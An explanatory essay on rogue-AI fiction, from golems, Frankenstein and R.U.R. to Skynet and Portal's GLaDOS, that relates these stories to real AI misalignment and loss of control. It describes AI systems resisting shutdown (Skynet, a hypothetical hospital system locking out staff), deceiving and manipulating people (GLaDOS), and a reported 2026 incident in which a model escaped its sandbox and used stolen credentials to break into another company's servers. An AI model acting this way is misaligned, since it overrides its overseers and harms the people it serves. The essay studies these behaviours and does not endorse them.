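# Fictional AI that turns on its creators, and how the stories shape ideas about AI risk

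## What is a rogue-AI story, and what is AI misalignment?

In a rogue-AI story, an artificial mind turns against the people who made it or run it. The best-known examples are the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew, and *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military network called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity. Writers told versions of the story long before computers existed, and game designers have since used it too. In *Portal* (2007), the computer GLaDOS lies to the player's character and then tries to kill her.

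AI misalignment, a term from research on real software, means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Rogue-AI stories overlap with this subject, and people often use the films to explain the research. But someone who knows *The Terminator* well could still have a poor idea of what a misaligned system would do.

Rogue-AI stories share tropes, which are plot devices, character types or images that recur across stories and that audiences recognise. HAL has become a trope. The children's film *WALL-E* (2008), for example, has a villainous spaceship autopilot called AUTO, which the Associated Press described as "very HAL-like" in WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026).

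Many stories about AI fall outside the definition. In *Simone* (2002), a film director uses a program to generate a perfect actress, who becomes the biggest star in the world. Any deception is by the director, and the program does what he asks. Other stories have friendly machines, such as the android officer Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the small title robot of *WALL-E*, and the household robot in Isaac Asimov's *Bicentennial Man*.

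GERTY, the computer of a lunar mining base in *Moon* (2009), is harder to classify. Its only companion, the worker Sam Bell, discovers that he is one of many clones, and GERTY helps him. WFAE's *4 films that show how humans can fortify* (2026) describes GERTY as putting Sam's well-being ahead of company orders. Audiences like GERTY for this and wouldn't group the film with *The Terminator*. The company that installed GERTY might object that it has stopped doing its job, so even in fiction an AI can be friendly without being obedient.

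### Skynet

James Cameron's first two *Terminator* films tell the rogue-AI story in its most familiar form. In the first, a cyborg travels from 2029 to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor. A soldier, Kyle Reese, follows it back to protect her. He explains that Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet, a network of defence computers that the military trusted to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat (the Americans as well as the enemy) and started a nuclear war. Sarah's future son John will lead the survivors close to victory, so Skynet has sent the cyborg to prevent his birth. Reese dies in the fight, but Sarah destroys the cyborg and survives, pregnant with John.

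*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war began. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human commanders. It learns very fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die. In the film's present, Sarah, John and a captured, reprogrammed Terminator find the engineer whose chip would have led to Skynet and persuade him to help them destroy his work.

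The films explain Skynet's revolt in a few lines of dialogue, which work because the screenwriters can leave so much out. They don't explain why a computer that learns quickly should become self-aware, or why self-awareness should change its goals. Skynet also has something like a fear of death, which doesn't follow from self-awareness but seems natural to an audience because people fear death. TARS, the robot in *Interstellar* (2014), talks, jokes and pilots a spacecraft but, as WTOP News observed, has no fear of its own destruction. Finally, Skynet treats all humans as its enemy, and goes to war with the whole species after a few frightened operators try to switch it off.

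None of this is a flaw in the films, because Cameron wasn't trying to forecast how software would behave. He fell ill in Rome in the early 1980s and dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion with kitchen knives in its hands, and he set out to write a slasher film around that image. On that account, Skynet is there to give the killer a backstory.

The sequel also contains an idea much closer to engineering. Its reprogrammed Terminator is the same model as the killer in the first film, with the same body and strength, and differs only in what it is trying to do. It obeys a ten-year-old boy, who forbids it to kill people.

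### AI systems, training and alignment

An AI system is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as recognising speech, choosing a route or drafting a letter. Programmers wrote many older systems rule by rule. Developers make most of today's systems by training, in which a program adjusts itself using examples.

Large language models matter most here. They are AI systems trained to predict text, and companies build current chatbots and software agents on them. Each model is a very long list of numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers give the model a large amount of text and have it guess each next word. A procedure measures how far off each guess was and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost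 any passage, whether from a chemistry textbook or a science-fiction novel.

A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through further stages of training, known as post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, or they score its attempts using human judges, other models or automatic checks, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser or command line and give it a task, which it works through in many steps without waiting for a person at each one.

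Developers choose the text, examples and scoring used to adjust the model, and its behaviour results from that adjustment rather than from instructions written line by line. They then have to test the model to find out how it behaves, and they can't test every situation it will meet. A scoring rule can also fail to capture what the developers intended, so that a model learns to earn the score while defeating the rule's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming.

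Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misalignment can be mild, as when a chatbot flatters its users although its developers wanted candour. It also differs from incompetence. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one has made a mistake, but it is misaligned if it learned the right date and gives a wrong one because false answers scored better in training. In practice, the two can be hard for an outside observer to tell apart.

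Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment alone doesn't cause this. Developers who find that their chatbot flatters people can retrain it or withdraw it. For people to lose control, the system must also be able to avoid correction, either through its own abilities or because people have handed so much over to it that switching it off would do too much harm. In *Terminator 2*, misalignment and loss of control arrive within moments of each other, at 2:14 a.m. There is no reason to expect that the two must coincide in real systems, and much of the practical work on AI safety consists of looking for misalignment while people can still prevent loss of control.

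### Harm for its own sake and harm on the way to something else

Malice means wanting to harm someone for its own sake, as opposed to harming them on the way to something else. ("Wanting", for a machine, can be shorthand. It need mean no more than that the system steers steadily towards some outcome. Whether it feels anything is a separate matter.)

Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of cutting its electricity bill, and the system turns off the pharmacy's vaccine refrigerators, which leads to patients being harmed. If an employee ordered this to hurt patients, it is misuse, and the employee is to blame. If the system did it to make patients suffer, the system is malicious. If the system did it to save electricity, it is misaligned but not malicious.

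One way to tell malice from indifference is to offer the system another way to lower the bill that is just as good by its own measure but leaves the refrigerators running. Of the two, only a malicious system has a reason to refuse, because it aims to cause harm.

Indifference is less worrying than malice in a weak system, but a capable system could end up in open conflict with the hospital without bearing it any ill will. If the pharmacist keeps turning the refrigerators back on, a capable system that is still trying to lower the electricity bill has a reason to lock the pharmacist out of the controls. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, because it can't save electricity while it is off. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps with almost any other goal.

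By this standard Skynet is a less clear villain than its reputation suggests. Reese says it saw people as a threat, and in the sequel it strikes when people try to turn it off, so both motives are self-protection. But the films also show machines herding survivors into extermination camps, and few viewers will think about instrumental goals after seeing that. *WarGames*, released a year before *The Terminator*, also has a defence computer and a looming nuclear war, but its computer isn't hostile. It doesn't distinguish a game from the real thing, so it nearly starts a war while trying to win one, and stops only when it works out that nobody can win.

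### Three questions that people run together

What the stories show, what audiences conclude from them, and what is true of real AI systems are separate questions. Watching the films is enough to answer the first. The second requires surveys and experiments on people, and the third requires tests of existing AI systems and arguments about systems that don't exist yet. The risk of losing control of AI could be real even if *The Terminator* is absurd as engineering, and an accurate film could still leave its audience with a false belief.

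People often conflate rogue-AI stories with AI misalignment. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), a review written forty years after the film's release, claimed in one sentence that experts consider homicidal AI a remote possibility and that images of murderous machines frighten people more than they should. The first claim is about technology and the second is about psychology, so evidence for one wouldn't settle the other. The review also recalled a 2023 complaint by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that every article about the company in its early days used the same *Terminator* photograph.

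In July 2026, news coverage compared a real AI incident to the Terminator films. An OpenAI model got out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the company was testing it, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press reported that 22 July had become known as "Skynet Day", which marks the date of the public alarm; the break-in happened earlier. The AP article, published by WTOP News as *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), opened by crediting Cameron with a warning and said Skynet now looked more like a forecast, but later cautioned that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?*, from the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro, traced the nickname to the internet and attributed the film comparisons to commentators on social media, but it follows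 the AP's account so closely that it adds little independent evidence.

The AP's description of the break-in is alarming, but it doesn't involve a machine becoming self-aware or hating humanity. Readers who know the films may supply both, as some have for machines that had not gone rogue in any sense. WTOP News also quoted a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the name Lavender, a tool the Israeli military uses to rank people by how likely they are to be militants. Lavender did not turn on anyone, and the grave moral questions about it concern the officers who use it and the institution that built it.

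On 20 September 2026, Elissa Nadworny, the presenter of NPR's *Cineplexity*, asked two colleagues what films about killer AI reveal about the present, and they read the films very differently. Scott Detrow, a news host, had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years, and the use of AI in drones over Ukraine had made him think about it more. He took the film's message to be that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill people, though he didn't believe that AI was anywhere close to taking over nuclear silos.

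Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, chose *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in to die. He was struck that the audience never learns what the robot has been thinking. He connected this with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did so to carry out a task, though nobody had told them to break in. The lesson he drew was that AI is unpredictable, which is much closer to misalignment than to malice, and he doubted that the world was headed for a *Terminator* scenario "just yet". Both men had been asked for film comparisons as part of a film segment, so we can't tell from the exchange how often people think this way unprompted, or whether films cause their worries or only help them describe them.

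## Where does the story come from, and why is it told so often?

Stories about artificial servants are nearly three thousand years old, and in the oldest of them the servants behave well. In Homer's *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the god of metalworking, has golden handmaidens who can think and speak and who help him at his forge. Talos, a bronze giant he also made, patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of imagined machines, read these figures as hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires. They found darker hints in the Middle Ages, when the scholar Roger Bacon and others were rumoured to have bronze heads that could answer any question. In those tales the head is destroyed, sometimes by people who don't trust it.

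### Golems and Frankenstein's creature

The golem of Jewish folklore is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words and puts to work. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, place it among the ancestors of the fictional robot because it escapes human control in many of the tales. This can happen without any ill will on the golem's part. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem has the Hebrew word *emet* (truth) on its forehead and grows a little every day. Its owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met* (dead). One man waits until the golem is too tall for him to reach the letter. He orders it to pull off his boots, and when it bends down to obey, he rubs out the letter and the falling clay kills him.

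Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the creation a grievance against its maker. Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles a man from parts of corpses and runs away when it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family, who drive it out when they see it. It kills Victor's young brother, then asks Victor for a mate. He starts to make one but tears her apart, partly because he fears that the couple would breed a race dangerous to mankind. The creature murders Victor's closest friend and then Victor's bride. It gains nothing from these last murders except Victor's suffering, so they are malicious in the full sense, but Shelley also gives it several chapters to explain how it came to want him to suffer.

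### Butler's machines

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the machines again have no grievance against their makers. A traveller reaches a country that has outlawed machinery, and gets into trouble for carrying a watch. Three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to ban machines. Its fictional author argues that machines have improved more in a few centuries than animals did in millions of years. Their lack of consciousness doesn't reassure him, because there was a time when nothing on Earth was conscious. He also dismisses the objection that machines can't reproduce without people, since red clover can't reproduce without bees. He points out that people already spend their lives shovelling coal into engines, and do it willingly because the engines are so useful. He concludes that machines serve in order to rule, and that they bear people no malice.

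The inhabitants in Butler's book destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they reached by haggling, before any can revolt. Butler was a satirist, so it is hard to say how much of the argument he meant. Frank Herbert set his novel *Dune* (1965) long after a similar purge, the "Butlerian Jihad". Blank points out in *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI* that Herbert's characters can travel between the stars but don't have even a pocket calculator.

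### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek replaced the lone creature with mass-produced workers in his play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), written in 1920. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, it opened in Prague early in 1921 and reached New York in 1922. The play is set in the island factory that makes the workers, each of whom does the work of two and a half men. They are biological, so "android" describes them better than "machine".

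Helena, who visits the factory and stays, wants the robots to be free. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, makes some of them more like people at her request. Governments arm robots as soldiers, and human beings, with no work left to do, stop having children. Gall gives one robot, Radius, the largest brain in the world. Radius smashes statues and refuses to work. Helena saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots, and he later leads the revolt. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They discover they can't make more robots because Helena has burned the only copy of the formula. In the epilogue, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

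An American newspaper immediately connected Čapek's play with Shelley. In the Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922), the inventor "goes into the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". The scale matters because Shelley's creature could ruin one man's life, and its descendants were only something Victor worried about, while Čapek showed the human species being replaced. His robots took over the factory, mistakenly believing that this also gave them the means of making more of themselves.

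### Asimov's reply

By the late 1930s American magazines had published many stories about robots that destroyed their inventors, and Isaac Asimov was tired of them. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex, and argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots just as people put hilts on knives and insulation on wires. He spelled out his safeguards in the story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov's robots must therefore put human lives before their own survival, unlike Skynet, which kills three billion people to protect itself.

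In "Runaround" the laws fail almost immediately, though nobody gets hurt. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, without telling him that their lives depend on it. Because Speedy was expensive, his manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in him, which makes him unusually protective of himself. The casual order draws him towards the selenium pool, but self-preservation drives him back from a danger near it, so he runs in circles at the distance where the two balance, babbling as if drunk. One of the men finally walks out into the lethal heat, and the First Law makes Speedy run to save him.

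As Osawa and colleagues note, the laws are a narrative device, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that one wouldn't predict from the laws alone. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that manage the world economy decide that the First Law protects humanity as a whole, and quietly take charge for humanity's own good. Asimov had removed the malice from his machines, but people still lost control to them. Later writers still created machines that rebel, including HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* (1999), which farm human beings. Critics have offered several explanations for why writers keep returning to such machines.

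### A revolt of slaves and workers

One explanation is that the artificial servant represents a slave, and its revolt represents a slave revolt or a workers' revolution. The origin of the word "robot" supports this. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces it to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and ultimately to a Slavic root meaning "slave". The Austrian Empire had abolished *robota* only in 1848, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* observes that feudal servitude was still close to Czechs' experience. Jordan argues that *R.U.R.* helped set the pattern for later Western robots as slaves struggling against their condition.

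*The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (LaGrandeur, 2012) looks at the subject from the owner's side. The scientists who founded cybernetics after the Second World War hoped their machines would give people mastery in a chaotic world, but LaGrandeur thinks such mastery is always fragile. In a book on the artificial servants of early modern literature, he describes a paradox in which an owner enjoys the power his servants give him but worries that they will displace him. This would explain why people who have never owned a slave still have the fear, since they only have to depend on someone else's work to feel it.

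*Blade Runner* (1982) fits the slave reading closely. Its replicants are manufactured labourers with a four-year lifespan, and one of them kills the head of the company that made him. A writer for Reactor described them as rebelling against both their creators and the corporate system that enslaved them. HAL fits the reading poorly, because he runs the ship, the crew treat him as a colleague, and he has no complaint about his position. He is still property, and his owners can switch him off when they like, but this doesn't explain why he kills, since it is true of every fictional computer, including the loyal ones.

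*R.U.R.* only partly fits the reading of these stories as slave revolts. That reading accounts for Radius, who tells Helena that he wants to be "master over others" when she offers him equality. It doesn't account for the fact that people have stopped having children and humanity is dying out before the revolt begins, because it has handed over everything that kept it alive. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek complained that critics had paid too much attention to the robots. He wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

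### The maker's punishment

On another view, the machine is there to punish someone who has claimed a power that belongs to God or nature. Cave and Dihal find this moral in the tales of the bronze heads. They also retell a probably untrue story about the philosopher René Descartes that began to circulate after his death in 1650. After his daughter Francine died of scarlet fever at the age of five, he was said to have had a clockwork copy of her made. In the story, suspicious sailors on a voyage to Sweden forced open the casket where he kept it, and the figure sat up to greet them. It had done nothing to them, but they were horrified that anyone had made it and threw it overboard.

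*Frankenstein*, which Shelley subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, is the obvious example of a creator punished for playing God, although one can argue that Victor's real offence was abandoning the creature, which would make the book a warning about neglect. Čapek said that Old Rossum, the elder of his two inventors, wanted to create a man to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum, a modern scientist with no interest in metaphysics, wanted only to manufacture. His motive, which is closer to greed than to blasphemy, is the one that fills the world with robots.

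Punishment should also fall on the guilty, but in *The Terminator* the dead are billions of people who had no part in building Skynet. Even the engineer behind its chip is a decent man who had no idea where his work would lead. If there is a sin in these films, it is the military's decision to hand control of its weapons to a computer, which shows poor judgement rather than pride.

### The need for an opponent

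A more mundane possibility is that writers need a villain. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four workshops that brought together more than 150 people between 2017 and 2018, argues that an engaging dystopia is much easier to write than an engaging utopia, because storytelling favours conflict and a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Film and television also need something an actor can play, which favours robots with human desires over problems such as a badly chosen scoring rule.

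Studios also have a financial reason to repeat the story. The Royal Society quotes Lana Wachowski, one of the two directors of *The Matrix*, who said that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones and that originality "cannot be economically modelled". This explains a sixth *Terminator* film better than the first, and it can't explain *R.U.R.*, whose first performers had no important backers. According to Engelsberg Ideas, they ignored instructions to wait for the National Theatre, went ahead on their own, and had to pay a heavy fine.

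The need for conflict explains *The Terminator* well, since Cameron began with a killer and worked backwards to a reason for him, but it doesn't explain E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's characters live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They come to worship it. Then it wears out, nobody remembers how to repair it, and they die. The story is tense and frightening without an opponent, so a machine doesn't have to turn on people to create drama. Even when a story needs a villain, the villain can be a person, as in many films with likeable robots. The need for conflict explains why something goes wrong in these stories, but not why the servant turns on its master.

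### The other side of a hope

Cave and Dihal have an answer to that. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) they surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality is the hope of much longer lives. Its counterpart is inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity.
- Ease is the hope of a life without work, and obsolescence the fear of becoming redundant, like the people in *R.U.R.*
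- Gratification is the hope that AI will fulfil one's desires. The corresponding fear is alienation, in which people become redundant to each other. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), for example, a young man falls in love with a woman who turns out to be an automaton, goes mad and kills himself.
- Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and uprising the fear that it will turn against them.

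Control links each hope to its fear. People can enjoy what a machine does for them as long as they decide when it starts and stops, but the same abilities become threatening when they lose that control. The link is closest for dominance, because a machine that gives its owner power over other people has to be able to defeat those who resist. It is more useful if it can act without waiting for orders, and more useful still if the enemy can't switch it off. A machine with all these abilities could also defeat its owner, and only its obedience protects him. In their earlier history, Cave and Dihal traced the tension to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

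Asimov argued in 1981, in a passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces, that as people moved from hand tools to devices they controlled less directly, they could imagine devices even harder to control than any they knew. Control, or the loss of it, was also a recurring theme of films about AI in an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which was presented at the Royal Society's workshops.

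Skynet is a textbook case of dominance turning into uprising, but *Frankenstein* doesn't fit Cave and Dihal's scheme as neatly. Victor dreams of banishing disease and perhaps one day reversing death, which belongs under immortality, yet he gets an uprising. A critic could also object that the scheme is too flexible, since almost any fear can be described as the loss of some hope. It also doesn't predict whether a writer will choose the hope or the fear. Cave and Dihal themselves say that every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Their account is still the best of the four at explaining why an *artificial servant* is such a promising villain, because the qualities that make it worth building also make it frightening. The need for conflict then explains why so many writers choose the fear. Slavery and hubris seem to matter more to particular works, especially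 Čapek's and Shelley's, than to why the plot keeps being retold.

### How many fictional AIs are hostile?

All of this assumes that rogue-AI stories are common, but little counting supports that assumption. The closest thing to a figure comes from robotics research. To collect moral dilemmas for testing real AI models, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked a large language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It listed 824 titles. For each, the model recalled the important moments, described what the machine did and invented alternative actions. Human raters then marked which actions they would want an AI to take. The fictional machines' choices matched the raters' wishes only 21.2% of the time.

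This figure counts decisions rather than characters, and a bad decision need not be a hostile one, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of fictional AIs are villains. The human-rated part of the benchmark covers only 51 questions. The list isn't a random sample of fiction either. The researchers asked for works with a moral choice in them, a language model is more likely to produce famous titles, and 95 of the 824 works are science books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with its imaginary AI that makes paperclips. The model didn't use the original texts, and it got some of them wrong. For example, it had Skynet launch its missiles to preserve life on the planet rather than to protect itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error and argue that a test of ethics doesn't need faithful plots. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the benchmark an unreliable measure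 of how AI behaves in fiction.

Osawa and colleagues chose their works more carefully. After online discussions with 15 members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, they recruited seven of them, six critics and a writer, to help select 115 fictional AIs. They scored each AI on nine characteristics and used statistical clustering, which produced four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The groups differ mainly in how intelligent and how human the AIs are, and a group can contain both friends and enemies. The experts were looking for variety, so counting the villains in their list wouldn't show how common villains are in fiction generally. The results do suggest that "friend or enemy?" is only one way to sort fictional machines, and perhaps not the first that people who know the genre well would think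 of.

### Is the revolt plot universal?

The Royal Society's account covers only the English-speaking West, which is an odd boundary because the golem comes from Jewish folklore, "The Sandman" is German and *R.U.R.* is Czech. An old Chinese story in the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, describes an inventor who presents King Mu with a mechanical man that sings and dances. As the performance ends, it winks at the king's concubines. The king is ready to execute the inventor, who saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. The mechanical man offends the king and nearly gets its inventor executed, but it doesn't rebel.

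Japanese stories include robot rebellions too, although people often contrast Western rebels with friendly Japanese robots, and the famous examples fit that contrast. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, who first appeared in the early 1950s, is a robot child who protects people, and Doraemon is a robot cat who looks after a hapless schoolboy. But Tezuka's own *Metropolis* (1949) has an artificial being who leads robots against humans, and in the film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993), robots built to do people's thinking for them take over and lock them up.

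Research from Japan doesn't settle how the proportions compare. *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a University of Tsukuba summary of a study of films, animation, literature and games, reports AI roles ranging from simple tools to helpers, partners and autonomous agents with their own goals. Revolt is therefore far from the only plot available, but neither the summary nor Osawa and colleagues give numbers for different countries.

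A comparison of national traditions would also have to account for borrowing. *R.U.R.* appeared in more than 30 languages within a few years, and a Tokyo theatre staged it in 1924, long before Tezuka drew his first robot. A robot revolt in a Japanese comic might therefore reflect a fear that people everywhere share, or only the influence of Čapek's play.

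## How does the Portal series portray an AI that deceives and harms people?

*Portal* (2007), a puzzle game by the American company Valve, tells a rogue-AI story with two characters. The player sees through the eyes of Chell, a test subject who never speaks. She wakes in a glass cell in the Enrichment Center, a laboratory belonging to a company called Aperture Science. GLaDOS (Genetic Lifeform and Disk Operating System), the computer that runs the laboratory, talks to her over loudspeakers.

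GLaDOS sends Chell through a series of sealed puzzle rooms called test chambers. Chell's only tool is a device that fires two linked holes, called portals, onto walls, floors and ceilings. Anything that enters one portal leaves the other at the same speed, so a player who jumps into a hole in the floor can shoot out of a hole in a wall and cross a wide gap. Many things in the chambers can kill Chell. When one does, the player restarts from a slightly earlier point to try again.

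*Portal 2* (2011) is a much longer game with a few more characters, but Erik Wolpaw, who wrote both games with colleagues, wanted the story to stay small. He said in Prima Games' *Portal 2* that it matters to Chell, GLaDOS and perhaps one other robot "and nobody else on the planet". GLaDOS spends most of her time targeting one person, unlike Skynet, which fights a whole species. Critics often group her with HAL and with SHODAN, the computer villain of *System Shock*.

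### From helpful instructions to the fire pit

GLaDOS gives useful advice at first. In Portal Wiki's *GLaDOS voice lines (Portal)*, a fan transcript of the first game, she tells Chell which floors will kill her and explains how portals affect momentum ("speedy thing goes in, speedy thing comes out"). Valve needed this advice to be correct because players had to learn the rules. In Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Portal*, a transcript of Valve's in-game commentary, the designer Robin Walker calls the game "effectively an extended player training exercise". Players who have survived by following GLaDOS's instructions have some reason to trust the next one.

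GLaDOS's first lie is small. She announces that nobody will monitor the next chamber, then admits that this was "an outright fabrication" required by test protocol. She promises to stop "enhancing the truth" after a countdown, but static cuts the countdown off. Several chambers later, she claims that she can no longer lie and adds that Chell will be missed when the testing is over.

GLaDOS also offers false reassurance. Before one chamber, she warns Chell that touching the floor will earn her an "unsatisfactory" mark on her record, followed by death. After Chell gets through, GLaDOS says that any appearance of danger was only there to improve the experience, although the floor could have killed her. GLaDOS's praise is equally hollow. She tells Chell that she must be the pride of "Subject Hometown Here", reading out a placeholder instead of the name of Chell's hometown.

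In the transcript, GLaDOS first offers Chell cake for giving up, though players remember it as the prize for finishing the tests. She says that the ninth chamber is impossible, apologises for it, and promises cake immediately if Chell quits. Players who carry on find an ordinary puzzle, and GLaDOS congratulates them on staying resolute. Later, she promises cake and grief counselling at the end of all the tests.

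In chamber 16, GLaDOS says that the usual room is closed for maintenance and that a live-fire course for military androids has replaced it, and she apologises for the inconvenience. The course is full of automatic guns that Valve designed to look like cute robots. Chet Faliszek, the other writer of the first game, says in the commentary that the team gave them innocent voices to contrast with what they do. When Chell survives, GLaDOS calls her an android, praises her and threatens her with "android hell" if she is ever defiant.

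In Chamber 17, GLaDOS begins to use guilt. A chute delivers a storage cube with pink hearts on its sides. GLaDOS calls it the Weighted Companion Cube and asks Chell to look after it. She says test subjects often come to see objects as alive, then repeats so many times that the cube can't speak that the player may start listening for it. At the end of the chamber she orders Chell to burn the cube in an incinerator, and the exit stays shut until Chell does. GLaDOS says that a panel of ethicists has absolved everyone involved, and that most Aperture engineers doubt the cube can feel much pain. Once the cube is burned, she says Chell killed her faithful companion faster than any other subject on record. The transcript has no alternative line for players who hesitated, so even someone who spent half an hour trying to save the cube hears it too.

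The scene began as a fix for a design problem. Players needed a box as a shield in this chamber, but testers kept leaving it behind. Valve had GLaDOS talk about the box "a lot", Faliszek says, and after that testers never wanted to part with it. The designers didn't want players carrying it for the rest of the game, so they added the incinerator. Valve gives no numbers, but a few lines of dialogue seem to have been enough to make testers grow attached to the box.

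The last few chambers contain gaps in the walls where someone has been hiding and has left drawings and scrawled warnings, including "the cake is a lie", which became the game's most famous joke. A comic Valve published before the sequel identifies this person as Doug Rattmann, an Aperture employee who hid from GLaDOS. His messages are the only thing in the test chambers that openly contradicts her, and a player in a hurry can miss them.

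In chamber 19, GLaDOS tells Chell that she will have to hand in the portal device, because regulations require her hands to be empty before she gets cake. A platform carries Chell past a sign promising cake and round a corner towards a pit of fire. GLaDOS congratulates her, promises that there is no chance of a dangerous malfunction because Aperture's equipment works safely at up to 4,000 degrees, and says goodbye. Chell can escape by firing a portal at a wall beyond the flames, but nothing on the screen tells the player this. *The Algorithmic Experience* (Burden and Gouglas, 2012) cites a talk in which the game's writers said that a small percentage of testers stayed on the platform until Chell burned, because they thought this was the natural end of the game.

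### Talking Chell back

When Chell gets away, GLaDOS says "What are you doing? Stop it!" She stammers "I... I..." and then claims that "we" are pleased that Chell passed the final challenge, in which "we" only pretended to murder her. Burden and Gouglas read this as the moment when she stops pretending to speak for a team of scientists. But in the transcript she returns to "we" immediately, and some time later she still claims that everyone is impressed, although no one else is there.

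As Chell climbs through the maintenance areas behind the chambers, GLaDOS tries her earlier methods again. She offers a party if Chell puts down the device and lies on her stomach with her arms at her sides. She says that somebody has cut the cake but there is some left, that she isn't angry, and that Chell is going the wrong way. She also recalls the fire pit as a funny moment they shared. When none of this works, she turns to guilt and insult, saying that good people don't end up here and that everything is Chell's fault. Finally she says "Turn back or I will kill you", which is probably the first time she is completely honest about her intentions.

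GLaDOS's voice changes as she loses control. Wolpaw says in the commentary that she speaks in a computerised monotone until the fire pit and becomes steadily more expressive after it. Up to this point, the player has learned the game by obeying the villain, which a film can't make its audience do, and now the player uses those lessons against her. At one point Chell passes through an old chamber and solves it in a way the tests didn't allow. The designer Realm Lovejoy says this was meant to feel like cheating the system.

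### The morality core

Chell reaches the room where GLaDOS hangs from the ceiling. GLaDOS announces a surprise, but a metal sphere drops off her instead. She claims never to have seen it and advises Chell to leave it alone. Then she asks whether Chell suspects reverse psychology, and tells her to pick it up. The player can't tell what GLaDOS wants, but the room has an incinerator, and the player learned to use one in chamber 17.

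When the sphere burns, GLaDOS's voice becomes smoother and less mechanical. She then works out that the sphere was a "morality core", which the scientists had fitted to make her stop flooding the laboratory with a deadly nerve gas. Without it, she turns the gas back on, and the player has six minutes to destroy her. Valve's fictional history of the company dates the original gas attack to its first bring-your-daughter-to-work day. In an early chamber, before the player knows about the gas, GLaDOS recommends that day as the perfect time to have one's daughter tested.

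The morality core did less than its name suggests. GLaDOS was wearing it when she sent Chell through live fire and tried to burn her alive, so it may have done little more than stop her from releasing poison gas. The other safeguard the game shows is a red telephone. Wolpaw explains that one employee's job was to sit beside it and call for help if the computer ever seemed to be becoming "sentient and godlike", but that the plan "didn't 100% work out".

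The player defeats GLaDOS by burning three more cores, each of which holds part of her personality. After the second, she says she had let Chell live out of curiosity, and that Chell has just destroyed that part of her. Meanwhile, she tries to convince Chell that Chell is alone in the world. She quotes a personnel file that describes Chell as a loner "whose passing shall not be mourned", and says it also calls her adopted. She says the Companion Cube would have come to Chell's party, but "you murdered him". She also warns that the world outside is worse than the laboratory. The warning may be true, because the game shares its setting with Valve's *Half-Life* series, in which aliens conquer the Earth.

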